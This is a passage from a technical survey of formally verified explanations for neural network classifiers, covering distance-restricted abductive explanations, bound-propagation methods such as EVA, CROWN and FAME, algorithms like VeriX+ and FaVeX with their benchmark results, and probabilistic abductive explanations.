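Up to a radius of 0.5, the empty set is enough because no allowed change can alter the class. Above 0.5, lowering x1 alone can alter it, so the explanation must include x1. {x1} is enough up to a radius of 2. Above 2, raising either x2 or x3 alone also changes the class, so the explanation must include all three features.

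The same input has quite different explanations under l-infinity, where every feature can move by the full radius at once:

| l-infinity radius | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | the empty set | none |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} | {x1, x2, x3} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {x1}, {x2, x3} | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {x1} | {x1} |
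| above 1, up to 2 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} | {x1}, {x2, x3} |
| above 2 | {x1, x2, x3} | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |

At a radius of 0.35, the class changes only if all three features change together, so fixing any one of them is enough to preserve it. {x2} would therefore be a correct explanation at that radius, even though x1 has far more influence. As the radius grows in this example, the number of abductive explanations falls from three to one and later from two to one, which contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's statement that it never falls. However, a weak abductive explanation at one radius is also one at every smaller radius.

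Under this equivalence, the adversarial test's two thresholds have a logical meaning. The irrelevant-set threshold is the radius up to which fixing the relevant features guarantees the prediction, and the relevant-set threshold is the smallest radius at which changing only those features can alter it. Hsieh and colleagues fix the number of features and look for the set with the highest irrelevant-set threshold. Finding the smallest distance-restricted explanation instead means fixing the radius and looking for the fewest features that guarantee the prediction within it.

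Hsieh and colleagues estimate the thresholds with attacks, which can refute an explanation at a given radius but can't prove that it holds. Fel and colleagues point out that a binary search over radii can find the minimum distance if a verifier replaces the attack.

### How large should epsilon be?

Wu and colleagues show how epsilon affects the explanation for a handwritten 0. When epsilon is 100%, each free pixel can take any brightness, and only some of the pixels are irrelevant. More become irrelevant as epsilon shrinks to 10% and then 5%, and the remaining pixels begin to trace the shape of the 0. At 1%, every pixel is irrelevant and the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the epsilon at which it becomes irrelevant, so that users can see how the explanation changes before choosing an epsilon.

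The radius matters just as much for tabular data. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks, each of which uses only a few features. For heart-disease records with 13 features, the average explanation contained 29% of the features at an epsilon of 0.1 and 61% when the continuous features could take any value in their training-data range. Their method uses a stricter condition than necessary, which can make explanations longer. But explanations from a version of the deletion algorithm grew similarly, from 27% to 54%, on the patients for whom it could finish.

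On diabetes records with eight features, Refaeli and colleagues also found the smallest explanation of each prediction by exhaustive search. At an epsilon of 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for each feature, these explanations contained 0.62 features on average. A non-empty explanation has at least one feature, so at least 58 of the 154 explanations must have been empty.

An empty explanation proves that the prediction is robust within the radius epsilon, but the prediction may still depend on the input. Suppose a model diagnoses flu in anyone with a temperature above 38 degrees, and a patient has a temperature of 40. If epsilon is half a degree, the explanation is empty, even though the model uses only temperature. If epsilon is three degrees, the explanation is {temperature}. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a larger epsilon whenever the explanation is empty.

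Choosing a radius for each patient in this way makes explanations harder to compare. A patient at 38.2 degrees would get {temperature} with a radius of half a degree, but the patient at 40 would need a much larger radius to get the same explanation. The difference reflects how close each patient is to the cutoff, not how much the model relies on temperature.

Limiting the radius also allows the same feature values to explain opposite decisions, which can never happen with unrestricted explanations. The toy classifier assigns (1, 1, 1) to class 1 and (1, 3, 3) to class 0. At an l1 radius of 1, "x1 = 1" is a correct and minimal explanation for both. This can happen only if the two inputs are more than twice the radius apart, because otherwise both guarantees would cover the point halfway between them, and it would have to belong to both classes. A bank that uses distance-restricted explanations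 could therefore give Clive and Bessie the same reason for opposite decisions, and both explanations would be correct within their radius.

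## Can bounds on a network's output rank its input features?

A distance-restricted explanation doesn't show which of its features matters most. EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis) uses a verifier's bounds to give every image region a score. Fel and colleagues introduced it in *Don't Lie to Me!* because sampling and attacks check only a few of the possible changes, while bounds cover every input within the perturbation radius at once. For an image divided into 64 segments, for example, LIME would need more than 10¹⁹ samples to try every combination of segments.

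### Interval propagation through one layer

Suppose a network has two inputs, a = 1 and b = 0, and each can change by up to 1. Its only hidden layer has two ReLU neurons:

- p = ReLU(a + b)
- q = ReLU(a − b)

The score for "cat" is p and the score for "dog" is q + 1. At the original input, p and q are both 1, so "cat" scores 1, "dog" scores 2, and the network predicts "dog".

Interval propagation passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Input a runs from 0 to 2 and b from −1 to 1, so a + b and a − b each run from −1 to 3. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so p and q each run from 0 to 3. Therefore, p − q lies between −3 and 3.

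These bounds are correct but wider than the true range, which is −2 to 2. For p to reach 3, a has to be 2 and b has to be 1, and then q is 1, not 0. Intervals treat p and q as if they could vary independently. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example with two hidden layers where the interval bounds on the output are −56 to 32 and the true range is −33 to 18.89.

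### Tighter bounds from straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of two numbers. If a neuron's weighted sum z can't change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line over the whole range. If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU has a bend, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes the two lines that enclose it:

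αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1

Here l is −1 and u is 3, so p is at most 0.75(a + b + 1), and q is at least α(a − b). Subtracting gives a bound in terms of the inputs:

p − q ≤ (0.75 − α)a + (0.75 + α)b + 0.75

With α = 1, the right-hand side is largest at a = 0 and b = 1, where it equals 2.5. With α = 0.75, it no longer depends on a, and the bound falls to 2.25, which is close to the true maximum of 2. CROWN, a widely used method, chooses a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron, while α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient descent, as *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) explains.

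In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. It first needs a range for every neuron. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) gets these ranges from an interval pass that takes little compute.

### From adversarial overlap to a score

Adversarial overlap measures how decisively a change within the radius can alter the prediction. For a predicted class c and a set B of allowed changes δ, it is

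AO(B) = max over δ in B and c′ ≠ c of [ f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ) ]

A positive adversarial overlap means that some allowed change makes another class win. In the example, the overlap is 1 because "cat" beats "dog" by 3 to 2 at a = 2 and b = 1. Robustness-S measures how far the input has to move before the class changes, whereas adversarial overlap fixes the distance and measures the winning margin.

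The exact overlap is too hard to compute for most networks, so Fel and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. They take the verifier's highest upper bound on the score of any other class and subtract its lower bound on the score of class c. If the result is below zero, no adversarial example exists in B.

The EVA score of a region u is the drop in this bound when u is held fixed:

EVA(u) = bound on AO(B) − bound on AO(Bᵤ)

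Bᵤ contains only the changes that leave u alone. The table applies this to the example.

| Method | Overlap, both free | Overlap, a fixed | Overlap, b fixed | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bound on the difference, α = 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Exact values | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Only b matters here, because with b fixed at 0, p and q are always equal and "dog" keeps its lead of 1. But intervals give a and b the same score. Even exact limits on each class's score would leave a and b tied, because the highest "cat" score and the lowest "dog" score occur at different inputs. The linear row avoids this by bounding the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores, while the published formula bounds each score separately.

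The first term in the EVA score is the same for every region, so it does not affect the ranking. EVA therefore ranks regions by the upper bound the verifier proves on the worst-case overlap when each region is fixed, with the lowest bound ranked first.

### What the score guarantees

Each overlap bound covers every change in its set. If the bound is below zero with region u fixed, u alone is a weak distance-restricted abductive explanation. The EVA score has no such guarantee, because the difference between two upper bounds can be higher or lower than the true drop. With intervals, a and b both score 1, although the true drop is 0 for a and 2 for b.

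Bounding the true drop would also require lower bounds on the overlap, which an attack can supply. If an attack on the example finds an overlap of 1, and the verifier proves that the overlap is at most −1 when b is fixed, then the true drop for b is at least 2.

Even the exact drop can miss important features. Suppose changing either of two pixels alone is enough to alter a prediction by the same margin. Fixing one leaves the other free to vary, so the overlap doesn't fall and both pixels get a score of zero.

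Fel and colleagues prove that EVA finds an optimal set of features under assumptions that rule this case out. They assume that the input has a single closest adversarial example and that the radius equals the distance to it. If this adversarial example changes k features, EVA ranks those k features first, and its relevant sets of k or more features have the lowest possible Robustness-S. The theorem does not cover smaller sets.

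The proof uses the exact overlap rather than the verifier's bound, and the experiments don't match the proof's assumptions. They used a radius of 0.5 for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, regardless of its distance to the nearest adversarial example. They also used the l-infinity norm, which allows every pixel to change by the full radius. For a linear model, the closest adversarial example in this norm changes every feature with a nonzero weight, so k includes every feature the model uses and the theorem doesn't help choose among them.

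A second theorem concerns stability. If the model's outputs change by at most L times any change in the input, moving the input by up to r changes a region's score by at most 4L(ε + r). The ε isn't needed for the exact overlap, because each of the two overlaps can change by at most 2Lr, and so the score can change by at most 4Lr. A verifier's bounds could still change by more.

### The comparison with ten other explainers

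Fel and colleagues divided each image into a 12 by 12 grid, scored the cells with EVA, and compared EVA with ten other explainers. They used Deletion, Insertion and µFidelity, all with random replacement values, and Robustness-S for the relevant set. The table shows five of the explainers on MNIST. They left Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ out of the MNIST comparison because the network had no convolutional layers.

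| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | µFidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-S (lower is better) | Seconds for 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 | 1.29 |
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.185 | 0.621 | 0.331 | 0.070 | 1.91 |
| RISE | 0.248 | 0.558 | 0.133 | 0.093 | 2.26 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 335 |

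EVA was the best explainer on the three removal-based metrics. Greedy-AS, which searches for features that are easy to attack, was slightly better on Robustness-S but took about 260 times as long. Fel and colleagues point out that Greedy-AS uses the same attack as Robustness-S, which favours it on that metric. But they ran Greedy-AS with 1,000 sampled subsets per step, while Hsieh and colleagues had used 5,000, so it might have done better on the other metrics with more subsets.

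On CIFAR-10, EVA again had the best Deletion and µFidelity scores. It tied for second on Insertion, behind Grad-CAM++. On Robustness-S, it came second with 0.025, behind Greedy-AS with 0.013.

EVA can also explain why the network didn't predict another specific class. On MNIST, Fel and colleagues computed one set of scores for brightening pixels and another for darkening them, then subtracted the second from the first. For a handwritten 4, the resulting map showed where adding or removing a stroke would move the prediction towards a 9.

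### Do tighter bounds give better explanations?

Fel and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with four ways of computing the bounds. "Forward" carries linear bounds from the input to the output, and "backward" is CROWN. The second column gives the average bound on the adversarial overlap, where a lower value means a tighter bound.

| Bounds | Average overlap bound | Deletion | Insertion | µFidelity | Robustness-S |
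|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| Forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| Backward | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |

The EVA paper concludes that tighter bounds give better scores and predicts that EVA will improve as verifiers do. The overall trend supports this, but the forward bounds did slightly worse than the intervals on all four metrics despite being much tighter. EVA also depends heavily on the verifier. With intervals alone, it would have scored worse than the plain gradient on every metric except Deletion.

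Another test replaced the verifier with random sampling. On CIFAR-10, the sampled version took about 15 times as long and did worse on Deletion and Insertion, but better on µFidelity (0.397 vs. 0.352) and Robustness-S (0.022 vs. 0.025). The evidence that verification makes EVA faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the explanations.

### ImageNet without the guarantee

The MNIST network had only five layers and 490 neurons. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues explained VGG-16, a much larger network, with a hybrid method:

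1. Draw random changes to the image from within the radius and run the network up to its next-to-last layer.
2. Record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer.
3. Treat these values as bounds and propagate them through the rest of the network.

This gives up the guarantee, because the samples may miss the most extreme values, sometimes by a wide margin. If a neuron adds up 10,000 pixel values that can each change by up to 5, the sum can change by up to 50,000. But random changes mostly cancel out, so the sum's standard deviation is only about 290, and even a very unusual sample reaches just a few percent of the true range.

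| Explainer | Deletion | Insertion | µFidelity | Robustness-S | Seconds for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (hybrid) | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.048 | 0.758 | 6,454 |
| Plain gradient | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.769 | 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.809 | 9.63 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.074 | 0.285 | 0.054 | 0.800 | 0.19 |
| RISE | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.154 | 0.818 | 1,215 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.612 | 180,056 |

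EVA had the best Insertion score, but only just ahead of Grad-CAM++, which was more than 30,000 times as fast. EVA came third on µFidelity, although the paper's text ranks it second. It came second on Robustness-S, with a score much closer to the plain gradient's than to Greedy-AS's.

### Was EVA the first?

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used a solver in 2018 to cover every value that the free features could take, and La Malfa and colleagues verified whole regions of word vectors in 2021. Later, Fel and colleagues still called EVA the first explainability method guaranteed to search its whole set of perturbations. They discussed the 2018 work but described it as limited to small problems and shallow networks.

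The narrower claim that EVA was the first to turn such bounds into a score for every region is easier to defend. EVA was also much faster than the earlier solver, which took almost a minute per MNIST digit on a network with at most 20 hidden neurons. But the solver proved that the pixels it selected were enough for the prediction, while EVA's ranking comes with no such proof. *FAME*, a 2026 paper co-written by Mélanie Ducoffe, who also co-wrote EVA, notes that hybrids like EVA often lose the mathematical properties of a formal explanation.

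### Bounds on the scores themselves

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) puts bounds on the attribution itself. A feature's SHAP value averages its effect over every set of other features. The method groups these sets by which features they must include or leave out. For each group, linear bound propagation gives lower and upper limits on how much adding the feature can change the output. Summing these limits, weighted by each group's share of the average, gives a lower and an upper bound on the SHAP value.

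Suppose the sets form two groups with equal weight. If the feature's effect lies between −0.2 and 0.6 in one group and between 0.1 and 0.3 in the other, its SHAP value lies between −0.05 and 0.45. Splitting the groups further tightens the bounds until they meet at the exact value. If one feature's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first certainly has the higher SHAP value. EVA's scores can't rank features by the true drop in overlap with the same certainty.

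The method found the exact SHAP values for one MNIST digit divided into 64 squares in 34 seconds. There are more than 10¹⁹ sets of squares, but the method could finish quickly because the network's output was constant over many of these sets. On tabular data, it found exact values for up to 25 features and useful bounds for one dataset with 60. Its bounds were loose for three other datasets with fewer features, so the number of features alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

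These guarantees cover only the calculation, so they don't show that the right quantity was calculated. The MNIST experiment replaced missing squares with zero, which makes the pixels black, so even the exact SHAP value of a square that is already black is zero.

Refaeli and colleagues also compute upper and lower bounds, for networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks. They bound how far each smaller network's output can move against the prediction when some of its features are free to vary. A verifier tests the midpoint of the remaining range and rules out one half, and they repeat this until the range is narrow enough.

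Other researchers use bounds to decide which features a verifier should try to free first. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) let one pixel vary at a time and rank the pixels by the lowest score the predicted class could get. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) instead use the predicted class's smallest lead over any other class.

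Both methods vary one feature at a time and fix the rest, whereas EVA fixes one region and lets all the others vary. If two pixels can alter a prediction only when both change, varying them one at a time may make each look unimportant, while EVA can give both a high score. If changing either pixel alone is enough, varying them one at a time reveals both, but EVA can miss them. A poor ranking does less harm in these two methods than in EVA, because they use it only to order a verifier's checks.

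## How large a network can be explained with a guarantee?

The time needed to compute a subset-minimal explanation depends on how many queries the algorithm sends to the verifier and how long each query takes. The number of queries usually grows with the number of input features, and the time per query can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU neurons.

Huang and Marques-Silva report that formal methods can explain networks with only about 20 ReLU neurons if the guarantee has to cover every value of the free features. They explained larger networks by limiting the guarantee to inputs within a perturbation radius.

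### Collision avoidance with 300 neurons

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs, five possible outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Huang and Marques-Silva picked three random inputs for each network and explained the predictions with the deletion algorithm and a verifier called Marabou. They limited each query to 4,800 seconds. The table summarises the 135 explanations at each radius, measured on the normalised input scale.

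| | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty explanations | 63 | 30 |
| Explanations with at least one timeout | 6 | 29 |
| Explanations that took over an hour | 5 | 32 |

Doubling the radius halved the number of empty explanations but made timeouts much more common.

The time also varied widely between inputs to the same network. At a radius of 0.1, explaining one network's prediction took 15 seconds for one input and 4.6 hours for another. The quick explanation contained all five features, so the verifier only had to find an adversarial example each time, which is usually faster than proving that none exists.

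One pair of results looks wrong. For one input, the explanation is empty at a radius of 0.1 but contains two features at 0.05, with no timeouts. If an explanation is empty at one radius, it must also be empty at any smaller radius.

### Fewer queries

The deletion algorithm needs only five queries for an ACAS Xu network, but it needs 784 for an MNIST digit. Wu and colleagues reduced this number in VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, by freeing features in batches. If the verifier proves that a batch is safe to free, every feature in it stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the batch in half and tries again, much like a binary search. Suppose a prediction has eight features and only the last one has to stay fixed:

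1. Free features 1 to 4. This is safe.
2. Free features 5 to 8 as well. The prediction can change.
3. Free only 5 and 6. This is safe.
4. Free 7 and 8 as well. The prediction can change.
5. Free only 7. This is safe, so feature 8 is the explanation.

The published algorithm takes six queries here instead of eight. It still tests feature 8 after step 5, although step 4 has already determined the result. If there were 1,024 features and only the last were needed, it would take 20 queries instead of 1,024. But if all eight features are needed, it takes 11 queries instead of eight, because every batch fails. Binary search keeps the order of the features, so it returns the same explanation as testing them one by one.

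QuickXplain also works in halves, but it starts by fixing features. If fixing the first half is enough to guarantee the prediction, it discards the second half. Otherwise, it finds which features in the second half are needed alongside the first half, keeps those, and then looks for unnecessary features in the first half. Wu and colleagues found that QuickXplain tends to give smaller explanations than binary search but takes longer.

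VeriX+ also saves time within each query. For a network with ten classes, the verifier may have to rule out nine rival classes separately. VeriX+ checks the highest-scoring rival first, because the query ends once the verifier finds any rival that can overtake the predicted class. Together, the changes in VeriX+ cut the time on MNIST by up to 90%.

VeriX uses replacement values to order the pixels, while VeriX+ uses a verifier's bounds. De Palma and colleagues compared the two orders on a network with 100 ReLU neurons. Explanations of traffic signs averaged 852 pixels with VeriX's order and 290 with VeriX+'s.

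Several processors can share the work, but *FAME* points out that this is safe only for adding features to the explanation. If freeing a feature lets the prediction change, the prediction can still change when other features are also free, so the algorithm can add all such features at once. It can't free features in the same way. If a patient has both sneezing and a headache, and either is enough for a flu diagnosis, each symptom is safe to free by itself, but freeing both can change the diagnosis.

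Grouping features into bundles, as Bassan and Katz did in 2023, also reduces the number of queries. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values but only 1,024 features if each pixel's three colour values are grouped. Bundling makes the explanation less precise, because a whole bundle has to stay in the explanation if any part of it is needed.

### Testing features on a smaller network

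Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation each query needs by merging neurons with similar outputs. For example, if many neurons have outputs close to 1, one interval can replace them. For each class, the smaller network gives a range of scores that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the prediction is also safe in the original network.

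Merging can make the ranges too wide to prove anything, so the algorithm restores neurons when necessary. For each feature, it does the following:

1. Check on the smaller network whether the feature is safe to free. If so, free it.
2. If not, take a possible counterexample and run it through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, keep the feature.
3. Otherwise, restore some of the merged neurons and try again.

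The smallest version has 10% of the original neurons, and each refinement restores another 10%. In a simplified example with three hidden neurons, fixing one input is enough to guarantee class 2. With all three neurons merged, the score ranges are 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2, which overlap and so don't prove the guarantee. Merging only two neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves the guarantee because they no longer overlap.

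If the algorithm finishes, it returns the same minimal explanation as deletion, provided the verifier can settle every remaining query on the full network. If the user stops it early, the explanation is sufficient but not necessarily minimal. The table compares both methods, first with a time limit and then without one.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius (l-infinity) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
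| Time limit, seconds | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pixels kept at the limit, deletion | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Pixels kept at the limit, merging | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |
| Seconds to finish, deletion | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Seconds to finish, merging | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |

The MNIST network had 1,400 neurons in seven hidden layers. The CIFAR-10 network was the largest of the three, with about 4.2 million weights, but its radius was only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. Bassan and colleagues chose this radius because the network wasn't very robust.

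A small increase in the radius can make an explanation much larger. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels and doubled the time needed to compute it.

When Bassan and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, merging cut the time by 29%, 25% and 29%, although they expect it to help more on larger networks. The explanations still took about four times as long for the largest network as for the smallest.

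### When the verifier keeps running out of time

The deletion algorithm keeps every feature whose query times out, so its explanations stay sufficient but get larger. On a big network, timeouts can account for every feature in the explanation. De Palma and colleagues tested CNN-7, a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17.2 million parameters, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. For three MNIST digits, the average explanation took four hours and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no adversarial example for any of those pixels, so the result didn't show whether any of them was needed.

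They therefore propose a "verifier-optimal" explanation, which sorts features into three groups:

- Invariant features can all vary together without changing the prediction, and the verifier has proved this.
- Unknown features are those for which the verifier ran out of time.
- Counterfactual features are those for which it found an adversarial example.

The explanation consists of the unknown and counterfactual features. Unlike the deletion algorithm, the new method lets unknown features vary in later queries, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. On the same three digits, the average explanation grew slightly to 457 pixels, but 207 of them were now counterfactual. The time fell to 74 minutes.

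However, a counterfactual feature may not be needed for the guarantee. In an example with nine features, the standard method proves that feature 8 is safe to free. The new method labels it counterfactual because feature 7 is unknown and can vary at the same time. The verifier hasn't proved that feature 7 is safe, so feature 7 might change the prediction on its own.

De Palma and colleagues also introduce FaVeX, a faster algorithm for both kinds of explanation. It starts with binary search but switches to testing features one by one as soon as one fails. It also reuses work from earlier queries. When a verifier can't prove a result directly, it splits the problem into cases by whether a ReLU neuron is on or off, and FaVeX can start the next query from the same cases. FaVeX can also start its search for an adversarial example from the most promising input in the previous search, changing only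 the newly freed feature.

The table shows the average time in seconds for three methods that use the same verifier. The explanations of the two convolutional networks, CNN-3 and CNN-7, are verifier-optimal. The neuron counts for these two networks are for colour images.

| Network and data | ReLU neurons | Radius | Pixels kept by FaVeX | One by one | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
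| FC-10x2, MNIST | 20 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| FC-50x2, MNIST | 100 | 0.2 | 82.7 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| CNN-3, MNIST | 24,600 | 0.25 | 254.7 | 1,165 | 1,027 | 613 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 230,000 | 0.25 | 456.7 | 7,980 | 9,165 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 16/255 | 733.3 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 6,533 |

FaVeX was almost nine times as fast as testing pixels one by one on the smallest network, but only 5% faster on CNN-7 with CIFAR-10. Binary search was slower than testing one by one on CNN-7, because most pixels stayed in the explanation and most batches failed. The CNN-7 results are averages over only three images. The explanations also included 58% of the pixels on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10, so they may be of little use to a reader.

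### Freeing many pixels with one set of bounds

*FAME* can free many features without testing them in a particular order. It uses CROWN to compute a straight-line bound on how far each rival class can catch up with the predicted class. The bound is a sum over features, so every feature has a maximum cost, which is the most it can reduce the predicted class's lead. A set of features is safe to free if, for every rival class,

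sum of the features' costs ≤ guaranteed lead over that class

Suppose the predicted class has a guaranteed lead of 10 over class 1 and 20 over class 2:

| Feature | Cost against class 1 | Cost against class 2 | Largest share of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The algorithm first frees C, the feature with the smallest share, and then A. Freeing both could reduce the lead over class 1 by 5 and the lead over class 2 by 11, which is still safe. Freeing B as well could reduce the lead over class 1 by 12, more than the lead of 10, so B stays in the explanation. This greedy choice doesn't always free the most features, but in the experiments it came within about nine pixels of the best choice on average.

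The bounds are loose when every pixel can vary, so FAME first assumes that at most m pixels vary at once. It tries different values of m and frees the largest batch it can prove safe. It then recomputes the bounds and repeats until it can't free another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time.

The result is sufficient but minimal only relative to the bounds, so a tighter verifier might free more pixels. FAME can therefore pass its result to VeriX+, which uses an exact verifier to look for unnecessary pixels. The table compares the methods at a radius of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. Each cell gives the average number of pixels and the time in seconds.

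| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 / 13.9 | 225.1 / 8.8 | 224.4 / 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 / 56.7 | 122.1 / 5.6 | 113.5 / 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 / 56.2 | 332.7 / 5.3 | 332.7 / 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 / 185.0 | 322.4 / 7.4 | 322.4 / 138.1 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. On the fourth, the fully connected traffic-sign network, its explanations were 6% larger, although the paper calls the reduction in size consistent. FAME's explanations can be smaller than VeriX+'s minimal ones because a prediction can have several minimal explanations of different sizes. The networks were small, with only 20 ReLU neurons in their fully connected layers.

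The largest test used a radius of 2/255 on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers. VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory, while FAME's repeated batches took an average of 32 minutes per image. A single round freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476, leaving 548 in the explanation.

The paper also reports that the full method, with the final one-by-one tests, freed an average of only 241 pixels. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages can't describe the same runs on the same images. If 241 is correct, the average explanation contained 783 pixels, or 76% of the image.

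### Training networks that are easier to explain

CNN-7 is unusually easy to verify for its size. Its developers used certified training, which makes a network's predictions provably robust within a chosen radius, in this case 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues used larger radii for the explanations. An ordinary network with 230,000 neurons would probably cause many more timeouts, so the CNN-7 results don't show that a verifier can explain every network of that size.

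Certified training also has limits on harder tasks. *FAME* notes that even robustly trained ImageNet models may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels.

Another approach is to train a network to output a sufficient set of features with each prediction. Bassan and colleagues list such self-explaining networks among the ways to avoid the computation that formal explanations require. But the training doesn't prove that the set is sufficient. A verifier could check this with one query instead of hundreds, though even one query may be too hard for a large network. Checking that the set is also minimal would take further queries.

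### The distance to models in use

CNN-7 has about two-thirds as many parameters as ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. But ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. FaVeX took about 6.4 seconds per pixel on CIFAR-10. At that rate, one explanation for ResNet-50 would take almost four days, even if each query were no harder than for CNN-7.

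The gap is far wider for language models, the largest of which have around a trillion parameters or more in 2026, roughly 60,000 times as many as CNN-7. None of the networks in these experiments is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer multiplies together values that both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound these products as well as the individual neurons. De Palma and colleagues say that verifiers must improve before their method can scale to other architectures, and that the method may need substantial changes to work on text because words are discrete.

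Bassan and colleagues ran one small language test, on a network that classifies medical questions for safety. Their method took 0.66 seconds on average and kept 6.67 features, the same number as deletion. The allowed changes apply to the sentence's embedding rather than its words, so the guarantee covers only the small classifier that takes the embedding as input, not the model that turns the sentence into numbers.

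## Can the guarantee be probabilistic, or be stated over concepts?

Strict abductive explanations can include most of the input, since another feature must be added whenever even one unlikely combination of the remaining features' values would change the prediction. A person would learn little about what the network recognised even from a shorter list of pixels. Some researchers therefore let the guarantee fail occasionally, and others state it over parts of objects or named concepts instead of pixels.

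### Keeping the prediction most of the time

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, replace "always" with a probability. For a classifier κ and an input v of class c, a set of features X is a weak probabilistic abductive explanation if

Pr( κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ

The user chooses the threshold δ. A set of features that reaches δ is a full probabilistic abductive explanation if no smaller subset of it also reaches δ. The probability depends on how the features outside the set vary, and Izza and colleagues assume that all combinations of their values are equally likely.

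The earlier example of the university applicant shows how this shortens an explanation. She has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the exam (E) and has good grades (G). The set {W, G} is a strict explanation of her admission.

| Features fixed | Combinations of the rest that lead to admission | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| W, G | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| W, F | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
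| W | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| G | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| F | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| none | 6 of 16 | 0.375 |

At a δ of 0.6, {W, G} shrinks to {W} or {G}. But these figures hold only if half of all applicants have each feature. If a fifth had each of the other three features, independently of one another, 23% of applicants with work experience would be admitted.

If δ is above 0.5, the same feature values can't explain both an admission and a rejection, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. A rejected applicant, such as someone with work experience and nothing else, may still have everything named in another applicant's explanation for being admitted.

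### Why the deletion algorithm can stop too early

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal strict explanation because fixing more features can never break a strict guarantee. But under a probabilistic guarantee, fixing another feature can make the prediction less likely.

Suppose a model predicts that a machine is safe if its cover is closed, unless exactly two of its three valves are open. The cover is closed and all three valves are open, so the prediction is "safe".

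| Features fixed | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|
| cover and three valves | 1 |
| cover and two valves | 0.5 |
| three valves | 0.5 |
| cover and one valve | 0.5 |
| cover | 0.625 |
| none | 0.3125 |

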